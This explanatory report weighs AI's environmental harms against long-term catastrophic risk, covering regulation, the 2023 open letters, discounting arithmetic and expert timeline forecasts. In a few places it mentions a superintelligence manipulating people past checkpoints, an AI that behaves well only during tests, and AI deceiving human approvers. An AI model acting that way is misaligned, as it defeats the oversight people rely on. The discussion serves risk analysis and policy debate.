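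Conservationists use AI as well. Software sorts millions of photographs from automatic cameras in forests and picks out the sound of chainsaws from hours of recordings. Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit, used machine learning to find ships in satellite images and showed that about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels don't appear in public tracking systems. Finding these vessels could do a lot of good, because overfishing is the leading cause of species loss at sea. But to stop them from fishing, someone still has to send a patrol boat or refuse to buy the catch.

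### Using AI to extract more

Oil and gas companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, choose where to drill and keep equipment running. The IEA estimates that AI could increase technically recoverable oil and gas reserves by 5% and make deepwater projects cheaper.

Using AI to extract more oil could matter more for the climate than all the servers do. The world has about 1.7 trillion barrels of proved oil reserves. Burning an extra 5% of that would release about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to some 200 years of data-centre emissions at today's rate. Total oil use wouldn't necessarily rise by that much, because demand limits sales and some of the new oil would replace more expensive oil from elsewhere. Still, cheaper oil is easier to sell. Companies that supply AI normally leave out what their customers do with it when they report its emissions.

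The same goes for other kinds of extraction. A model that helps patrols locate fishing boats could also help crews locate fish, and better maps of mineral deposits could lead miners into forests that were previously not worth clearing. Estimates of AI's benefits rarely subtract the harm from such uses, so they probably make its overall effect look better than it is.

### Harm without a misaligned machine

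AI can cause this harm without having goals of its own. People invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025, and people decide whether to power them with gas or wind. At least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centres by late that year.

People can therefore reverse these decisions with ordinary environmental law, without solving any problem in AI alignment. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion. A regulator can refuse a permit for a turbine, limit how much water a site may pump or make a company publish its meter readings. Some projects would move to places with weaker rules, but a data centre is a large building with a known owner, so it is much easier to regulate than an agent that can copy itself.

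## What do the two sides of the short-term and long-term dispute claim?

Governments already know how to limit a data centre's exhaust or water use, but people disagree about whether such harms should take priority over the dangers of future AI. They usually call this a dispute between *short-term risk*, meaning harm from AI that exists now or will exist soon, and *long-term risk*, meaning severe harm from much more capable AI in the future. These labels leave out much of what the two sides disagree about.

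### What the labels mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers were using "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things:

- *Capability*: whether the harm comes from today's AI or from something much more advanced.
- *Impact*: whether the effects come soon or much later.
- *Certainty*: how well people understand the harm and how sure of it they are.
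- *Extremity*: how large the harm could be.

Capability, impact, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two concern time, while the last two are more like reasons for choosing one problem over another. Writers often switched between the four. One career guide, for example, defined near-term issues as those society faces today, but long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

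Three environmental cases show how differently the scales can run.

| Case | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon from data centres | Today's AI | Emissions now, warming for centuries | Fairly well measured | Under 1% of world emissions so far |
| A machine economy that displaces farmland | AI and robots that can do nearly every job | Years or decades after automation | Speculative, though it relies on familiar market forces | Mass hunger and the loss of most wild habitat |
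| A superintelligence that uses up the Earth | Far beyond the best humans | Perhaps soon after such AI exists | Very speculative | The loss of nearly all complex life |

Carbon from data centres is short-term in capability, because existing AI already causes it, but long-term in impact. Superintelligence could be the reverse, since it doesn't exist yet but might do its damage quickly. If it arrived within a few years, as some people expect, it might ruin the planet before a gas plant built today is retired. So someone who cares most about people in the year 2300 has reason to worry about carbon, and even someone who cares only about people alive now may have reason to fear superintelligence.

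The machine economy falls between the other two cases on capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that sorting problems into two groups leads researchers to neglect those in the middle, including the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI.

The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's warning had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thought nobody could, and compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison is harder to defend now than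 it was in 2015, because agents can now finish a week's skilled work.

### The case for putting present harms first

Many of the best-known statements on both sides date from 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, replied in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media,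 but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

Those who emphasize present harm are arguing about responsibility as much as timing. In their view, people who discuss what "AI" might do to the planet may forget to ask which company is pumping water from a particular aquifer.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Nature's June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, objected that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.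 It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that the statement doesn't mention catastrophic climate change, which has "very likely already begun".

Most of the harms these critics describe are social. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. Some critics also make an environmental case. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* gives an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons (1.4 million litres) of water a day for cooling, and notes that nobody can work out AI's full impact because the data isn't public. It concludes that a focus on imagined risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI already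 affects.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp make a similar complaint about *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They cite an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on the great challenges that very advanced AI would bring. The essay covers new weapons and a race for resources in space, but not the environmental damage from AI's energy use. Other writers expect AI to help develop fusion power, which would solve the problem. Müller and Spielkamp ask what happens if fusion comes too late, or if it provides clean power but does nothing for a town that is short of water.

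Waiting could also make the damage harder to undo. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, warn of *lock-in*. Once a society depends on a particular kind of AI infrastructure, it may be unable to change the mines and supply chains that infrastructure relies on, and the harm to nature keeps growing.

Not all the critics think AI's environmental harm is large. In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and colleagues call AI's carbon emissions "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole. They would rather people addressed surveillance, disinformation and AI's effects on jobs.

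### Would people have time to stop it?

Richards and colleagues also argue that extinction is very unlikely. One species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they think AI is in no position to do any of these to people. AI depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. Before AI could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each step would be a *checkpoint*, where people could see the danger growing and intervene. Since "data centers do not build themselves", the growth of AI's energy supply is another checkpoint.

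A checkpoint helps only if people are willing to stop there. In Critch's production web story, competition drives companies past every checkpoint. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence existed, since it could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into giving it what it needed. They point out that people who fear extinction believe in checkpoints too. The open letter of March 2023 was an attempt to use one.

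AI depends on people such as engineers and electricians, but that doesn't protect frogs or other species it doesn't need. Richards and colleagues give an example of how little intelligence a mass extinction requires. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three quarters of all species. The example is a good answer to the claim that cleverer species naturally wipe out less clever ones, but it also supports the fear that a machine economy could ruin the biosphere just by growing.

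### The reply from people who fear extinction

Brauner and Chan (2023), two volunteers who helped to draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, answered its critics in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME magazine. They note that most of the signatories were academics who didn't work for AI companies, and argue that present harms and the risk of extinction have the same two root causes. The first is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what its designers intend. For example, a health system used software to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the software used past spending on a patient's care as the measure of need. Because less money had gone to Black patients, the software discriminated against them. Spending was a proxy goal, like factory output in the island example. The second cause is competition without much accountability, which leads companies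 to release AI before they have tested it properly.

Brauner and Chan also object to treating the danger as remote. Even if AI that outsmarts people were twenty years away, that would leave little time to build international institutions to control it. People who work on climate change routinely plan that far ahead while also dealing with this year's floods and air pollution.

Some warnings from this side do mention nature. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* quotes a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that says unchecked AI could end in "a large-scale loss of life and the biosphere".

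The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Roughly one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident. Price suggests that figure as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI, which could destroy eight billion lives, "not to mention the future of the biosphere". Anyone who wants to set the danger aside must therefore be extremely sure, and he thinks Nature's editors had no basis for such confidence.

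Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it the top priority. Müller and Spielkamp similarly object to multiplying a 1% chance by an almost endless number of future generations.

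But the case for concern holds even if we count only finite losses among people alive today. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Price adds that the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Müller and Spielkamp's better objection is that a figure such as 1% is somebody's opinion, not a measured frequency. Price accepts this but thinks we have to decide using rough estimates anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. People judging the risk of the Challenger launch had no large statistical trials either.

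Price's principle shows that the danger deserves serious attention, but not how much we should spend on it. If nothing we could do now would lower the 1%, spending money on it would save nobody. People can also use this kind of calculation to excuse almost any harm to a small group. An official could tell a village whose well has run dry that its loss is negligible next to 80 million lives. Müller and Spielkamp want to protect basic rights so that nobody can trade them away like this.

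### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Both sides could be right about the size of their own risk and still compete for attention. According to Richards and colleagues, this might happen because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people take their cues about what matters from one another. Richards and colleagues also claim that a focus on extinction hinders work on known harms, but not the reverse. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because if attention is limited, either concern could crowd out the other.

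Swoboda and colleagues divide the distraction claim into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, executives who dominate debates on policy, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. In each case they ask whether the effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms. They find little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, for instance, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They do accept that there are some trade-offs. Time spent removing biased text from training data may do little to prevent extinction. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause.)

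Attention could mean public worry, money, laws or researchers' time, and the evidence is best for public worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

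The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
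| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, their ratings of it should have fallen. Only one did, the May rating of its impact. That drop just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing, and it disappeared when they repeated the experiment. Only three results met the standard, the two increases for existential harm and the first increase for immediate harm. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

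The samples are large and the replication is reassuring, but reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of alarming news. The immediate harms Hoes and Gilardi discuss are also mainly bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about concern for water or climate.

People who want the public to act on extinction risk may even need to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

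*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on individuals can't show what happens inside foundations or governments, and treats the effect on funding, agendas and regulation as an open question.

Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, has given $336 million to research on AI safety. That is far more than organisations concerned with present harms usually receive. But it doesn't show that those organisations lost money, since the same donors might otherwise have paid for malaria nets or pandemic research. Some funding for work on present harms grew after the extinction statement. The Ford Foundation gave the DAIR Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised its annual funding by about 65%. That November, ten American foundations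 announced that they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's present harms. Funding therefore did not collapse immediately, though it may have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

The evidence from policymaking is mixed. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that catastrophic risks dominated the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, at the expense of well-documented harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. They found that national and state politicians were still dealing with present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

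Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it concentrated on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller ones. So in at least one case, concern about other harms helped defeat a law meant to prevent catastrophe, the reverse of what Richards and colleagues expect. Britain's House of Lords has also made the distraction claim, saying that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

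Environmental politics gives the distraction claim little support. People who live beside a gas turbine notice it whatever summits discuss, and local opponents were still delaying American data centres in 2025, two years after the extinction statement.

Published papers show roughly how researchers divide their time. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their keywords. About 45% dealt only with *safety*, the field that includes extinction risk, and 46% only with *ethics*, which concentrates on present harms. Just under 10% dealt with both. Among people who had written at least two of the papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. The two groups therefore work mostly apart, but neither has driven the other out of the conferences.

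Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the links between the fields depend dangerously on a few people, because 58% of the shortest co-author chains from one field to the other pass through the best-connected 1% of researchers. That figure is less striking given that it was still 53% when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the researchers.

Researchers in both fields seem to spend little time on nature. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers, published up to 2023, on the harms of large AI models. Bias appeared in 71 of them, damage to the environment in 19 and extreme or catastrophic risks in only 2. If work on another subject was keeping researchers from studying AI's environmental effects, that subject was more likely bias than extinction.

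### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, saw no need to choose between present and future dangers, well before the arguments of 2023. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) proposed three kinds of work that would help with both. AI researchers should value benefit to society over technical progress for its own sake. They should study how to prevent negative side effects, whether from a military drone that kills civilians or from a superintelligence built to trade shares. Governments should hire people who understand AI well enough to regulate it. Both sides could use research on side effects such as SafeLife, the simulated world in which agents damage patterns that nobody told them to protect.

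Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow the *incompletely theorised agreement* from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits disputes that nobody can resolve soon and practical problems that can't wait. The countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached this kind of agreement. Similarly, a farmer worried about her well and a researcher who fears superintelligence could both support a law that makes data centres publish their meter readings.

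Stix and Maas use historical examples to argue that divided experts lose influence. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two prominent scientists made nanotechnology look like a dispute between two irreconcilable camps, and the field missed a chance to shape policy. Scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped to bring about the arms-control treaty of 1972. Three or four such examples can't prove that unity made the difference, but ministers have an obvious reason to ignore advisers who contradict each other in public.

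Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend a chart that companies already use to place each risk by its likelihood and impact. They tentatively place the environmental effects of data centres at high likelihood and low or medium impact, and extinction through runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. They point out that a chemical company has to prevent spills now and also prepare for the day when its whole business becomes untenable. Sensible managers would respond to each risk in proportion to its size and check that the responses didn't conflict, rather than make the two executives responsible argue over which risk is real.

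The chart makes disagreements visible, but people still have to agree where to put each risk. Some critics would refuse to take part because they think even discussing extinction risk on neutral terms helps the wrong people. Sætra and Danaher report that Bender doesn't regard people who warn of extinction as "natural allies", and that Gebru and the writer Émile Torres link longtermism to an ideology rooted in eugenics.

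Despite the dispute, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed a joint statement against AI harms in 2023. Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

People who fear long-term danger from AI also have a practical reason to care about its present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse. Müller and Spielkamp describe one way this could happen, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then can't deal with a catastrophe. If a country can't make one company turn off an unlicensed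 turbine, it is also unlikely to be able to stop automated factories across a continent.

### Measures that would protect the environment either way

Brauner and Chan list four measures against the shared causes of present and future harms: public oversight of computing power, independent audits of AI companies, human control of critical decisions, and more funding for safety and for research on AI's effects on society. Most of these would need only small changes to protect the environment as well. The table applies them to the three environmental cases and adds resource limits, which turn Richards and colleagues' energy checkpoint into a rule.

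| Measure | Harm from data centres now | A machine economy that takes land | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures for each large site's power, water and computing capacity | Identifies the sites that do most harm | Gives early warning of rapid growth | Reveals who could train a very powerful model |
| Limits on power, water and land in every permit | Reduces the harm directly | Works if nearly all countries take part | Slows training, which gains time |
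| Outside audits that test agents for damage to nature | Little effect | Could catch agents that clear habitat to meet a target | Helps unless the AI behaves well only during tests |
| Human approval before AI changes how a dam, pump or mine runs | Prevents some accidents | Helps while people can still afford to refuse | Weak against an AI that can deceive people |

Publishing figures, such as electricity use, is probably the easiest place to start. A site's electricity use is a good guide to both its pollution and its computing power, so the same meter reading would help a local campaigner and an inspector looking for secret training runs. Limits on resources would do more but meet more resistance, because they restrict what companies can build.

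The two sides would disagree about other measures. Replacing gas turbines with solar power would cut emissions but would not make AI safer, and more plentiful electricity might even speed up its development. More efficient chips have the same drawback, since a company can use them to train a larger model with the same amount of power. Conversely, a laboratory could guard its models perfectly against theft and escape while draining the local river to cool its hardware.

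## How does the assumed time horizon change which risks come first?

Some measures help against only one kind of harm, so someone has to decide which harm to tackle first. The decision can depend on how many years they take into account. "Time horizon" can mean three different lengths of time:

- *Arrival* is how long it will be until the harm begins.
- *Duration* is how long the harm lasts.
- The *counting period* is how far ahead someone adds up the consequences.

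Arrival and duration are facts about the world, even if nobody knows them yet, but the counting period is a choice. Someone who counts only the next five years leaves out both a superintelligence that arrives in 2040 and most of the damage from the carbon dioxide that data centres emit now.

### Two invented harms

Suppose harm A, such as pollution from data centres, does 1 unit of damage a year, starting now and continuing for ever. Harm B, such as a machine economy that takes over most wild land, has a 5% chance of doing 40 units of damage a year for ever, starting in year T. Its expected damage is therefore 5% of 40, or 2 units a year, from year T onwards.

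Over the next H years, harm A costs H units and harm B costs an expected 2(H − T). Harm B is larger if 2(H − T) > H, which simplifies to

H > 2T.

If harm A causes 1 unit of damage a year starting now, and harm B causes 2 units a year starting in 10 years, someone who counts 15 years ahead gets 15 units for A and 10 for B. Someone who counts 30 years ahead gets 30 for A and 40 for B. They rank the harms differently even though they agree on every fact.

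Over a very long time horizon, the harm that lasts longest tends to come first, and that may be one that has already begun, such as the loss of a species. Suppose harm B lasted only 30 years before the land recovered. Its expected damage would then never exceed 60 units, while harm A's would keep adding up. Harm B would be larger over time horizons between 20 and 60 years, and harm A would be larger over longer ones.

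### Giving less weight to later years

Both totals are infinite if the harms last for ever and every year counts equally. Economists usually avoid this with a discount rate, which gives later losses less weight. At a rate of r, a loss t years from now counts for e^(−rt) of its full size. Harm A then totals 1/r and harm B totals 2e^(−rT)/r, so B is larger if

T < ln 2 / r.

At 3% a year, harm B comes first if it would start within about 23 years; at 1%, within 69 years.

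The table shows what happens when the chance of harm B changes.

| Chance of harm B | Expected cost per year once it starts | Years one must count if B starts in year 10, without discounting | Latest start that puts B first, at 3% | Latest start that puts B first, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | B never comes first | B never comes first | B never comes first |
| 3% | 1.2 | 60 | 6 years | 18 years |
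| 5% | 2 | 20 | 23 years | 69 years |
| 10% | 4 | 13 | 46 years | 139 years |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 100 years | 300 years |

If the chance is below 2.5%, harm B causes an average loss of less than 1 unit a year even after it starts, so it never comes first, however far ahead one counts. Much of the apparent dispute about time is therefore about probability. The size of the loss matters just as much. If harm B caused a loss of 4,000 units a year, any chance above one in 4,000 would put it first for someone who counted far enough ahead.

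Economists give two main reasons for discounting, and often combine them in a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is pure impatience, g is how fast people are getting richer, and η is how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and about 1.3% for g, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. At that rate, harm B comes first if it would start within about 50 years. The economist William Nordhaus used a much higher rate, based on market returns, and recommended slower cuts in emissions.

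Discounting future harm only because it comes later is hard to defend when lives are at stake. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today would count about as much as three million deaths in 500 years. Growing wealth is a better reason to discount, since a lost dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. But this reason applies poorly to nature, because forests are getting scarcer while other goods become more plentiful. If the value of a wild forest rises by 2% a year relative to other goods, a 3% discount rate for money becomes a 1% rate for forests.

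A low discount rate also raises the estimated damage from today's emissions. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $120 of damage at a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. Data centres emit about 180 million tonnes a year, so these rates put their yearly damage between about $22 billion and $61 billion. Someone who gives more weight to the future should therefore worry more about both present harm and long-term danger.

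People who are unsure of the right discount rate shouldn't just average the possible rates. Suppose 1% and 5% seem equally likely. Their average, 3%, would put harm B first only if it started within 23 years. Averaging each harm's discounted total at the two rates instead extends the limit to about 53 years, because the distant future counts for much more at the lower rate.

### When might AI match the best experts?

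T depends partly on when very capable AI arrives, and several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier in late 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away.

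Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little sign of AI producing powerful new questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models. He expects AI to be very good at searching for such methods and to fit a great deal of progress into one year.

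The forecast is weakest where it moves from mathematics to all other work. Patel's (2026) *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* includes a complaint from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what the forecast describes. Patel agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. The forecast would come true only if faster AI research gave models those abilities within a few years.

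In Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, the other researcher, puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to automating AI research and that progress would probably accelerate sharply afterward. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that this self-improvement would continue for long.

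These dates are for very capable AI. Damage to the biosphere would come later if it came from industrial growth. If machine industry starts as slowly as Binder expects, it would need about nine years to reach the scale at which waste heat or solar panels do enormous damage. The table adds those nine years to each forecast and gives the counting period that puts harm B first when harm B has a 5% chance.

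| Forecast | Years from 2026 to the AI | Years from 2026 to large-scale damage | Years one must count for B to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: superintelligence in 2027 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Patel: best experts matched by 2030 | 4 | 13 | 26 |
| Erdil: full automation in 2040 (median) | 14 | 23 | 46 |

With a 3% discount rate and no end date, the cut-off is 23 years. Harm B therefore comes first on Kokotajlo's and Patel's dates, and the two harms are almost exactly equal on Erdil's median date. Even on the latest of these dates, the "long-term" danger could arrive within the working life of someone who is now 40. The nine years could be too few, since AI that matches experts at desk work would still need capable robots. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, a much simpler task than running a mine.

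Assuming a single start date also slightly understates harm B. If harm B has the same chance of starting each year until it starts, it ranks first at a 3% discount rate whenever the average wait is under 33 years, compared with 23 years for a fixed date. The limit is longer because the chance of an early start raises the expected discounted harm more than the chance of a late start lowers it.

An early start date for harm B affects the order of work as well as the size of the harm. People can reduce harm A at any time, and each year of delay adds 1 unit of harm. They may have to prevent harm B before it starts, because machines that already control most of the economy would be hard to stop. If prevention takes four years and harm B starts in year 4, the work has to begin now. If harm B starts in year 40, people could spend decades on harm A first, as long as they could tell when to switch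 to harm B.

Some forecasts would change the 5% as well as the date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, on the present path, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano also gives a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can. A disaster for people may not damage the biosphere, so 50% is too high for harm B. Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity in 25% of takeovers, which is a rough guide to how often the biosphere would also be badly damaged. If all of Christiano's disasters were takeovers, multiplying the two figures would give harm B a chance of about 12%, and it would come first at 3% if it started within about 50 years.

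Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thinks many people moved their dates too far after METR's November report on Anthropic, and advises readers to be ready for 2029 to look mostly normal. He adds that a quiet 2027 wouldn't discredit people who had said upheaval was possible. Still, someone who now finds Kokotajlo and Erdil equally credible, and treats their figures as exactly 50% and 20%, should lower their credence in Kokotajlo's view to about 38% if 2029 begins without such AI.

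### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares present and future dangers on one scale. It uses a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The panel had 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

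The experts looked five years ahead, to 2030. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because they thought three would tie the answers too closely to current AI, and 10 to 15 would add a great deal of uncertainty without making the results clearly more useful. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming no new safeguards and then assuming practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for six of the 24 risks.

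| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

The 17% for environmental harm is less certain than the other figures because it comes from PPC Land, a trade news site that misreports the panel's most common concern. If it is right, the figures for environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals are about equal before safeguards, but the experts expect safeguards to reduce environmental harm less. With safeguards, environmental harm is one of only five risks that stay above 10%, while AI pursuing its own goals falls to 10% or less. Some of the danger from misaligned AI also falls under "dangerous capabilities", which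 covers harm from misaligned systems as well as from people who misuse AI.

The comparison is shaky because different people rated each risk. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, while 125 counted themselves experts on AI pursuing its own goals. One panellist expected environmental damage from well-managed companies to stay minor or moderate, while another called it a top risk because nobody was likely to tackle it in the current political situation. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than proven forecasters do.

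"Environmental harm" in the study means AI's own footprint, such as its electricity use and hardware. It leaves out a machine economy that takes over farmland or a superintelligence that uses up the Earth. The ranking therefore can't show which route is more dangerous for the biosphere.

The 12% is also less alarming than it sounds because $100 billion of damage would count as a catastrophe, as would more than a million deaths or ecological collapse across a continent. If AI's carbon emissions grew in line with the IEA's projection for its electricity use, those from 2026 to 2030 would do about $130 billion of damage at $190 a tonne. Most of that damage would come after 2030, so an expert's answer could depend on whether they counted harm when AI caused it or when people suffered it. The scale places the extinction of species one level below catastrophe, alongside financial losses of $100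 million to $10 billion, and doesn't directly include harm to animals.

A five-year limit also excludes much of what people fear from general AI. In the invented example, harm B would rank first only if it started within two and a half years. The panel finished its work a year before AI began solving famous mathematical problems, and its members might now expect dangerous systems sooner.

### The far future

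Longtermists choose a very long time horizon. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill justify this by the number of people who could live in the far future. Suppose 100 trillion people will be born if humanity survives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 lives on average, more than most present-day projects could save.

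Thorstad, who also criticised the argument about power-seeking AI, thinks such sums are far too optimistic. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he asks what happens if the danger never goes away. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let the chance of extinction be q in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − q) / q.

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, they gain f × v, where v is the value of one century. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v, because humanity still faces the same danger in the next century.

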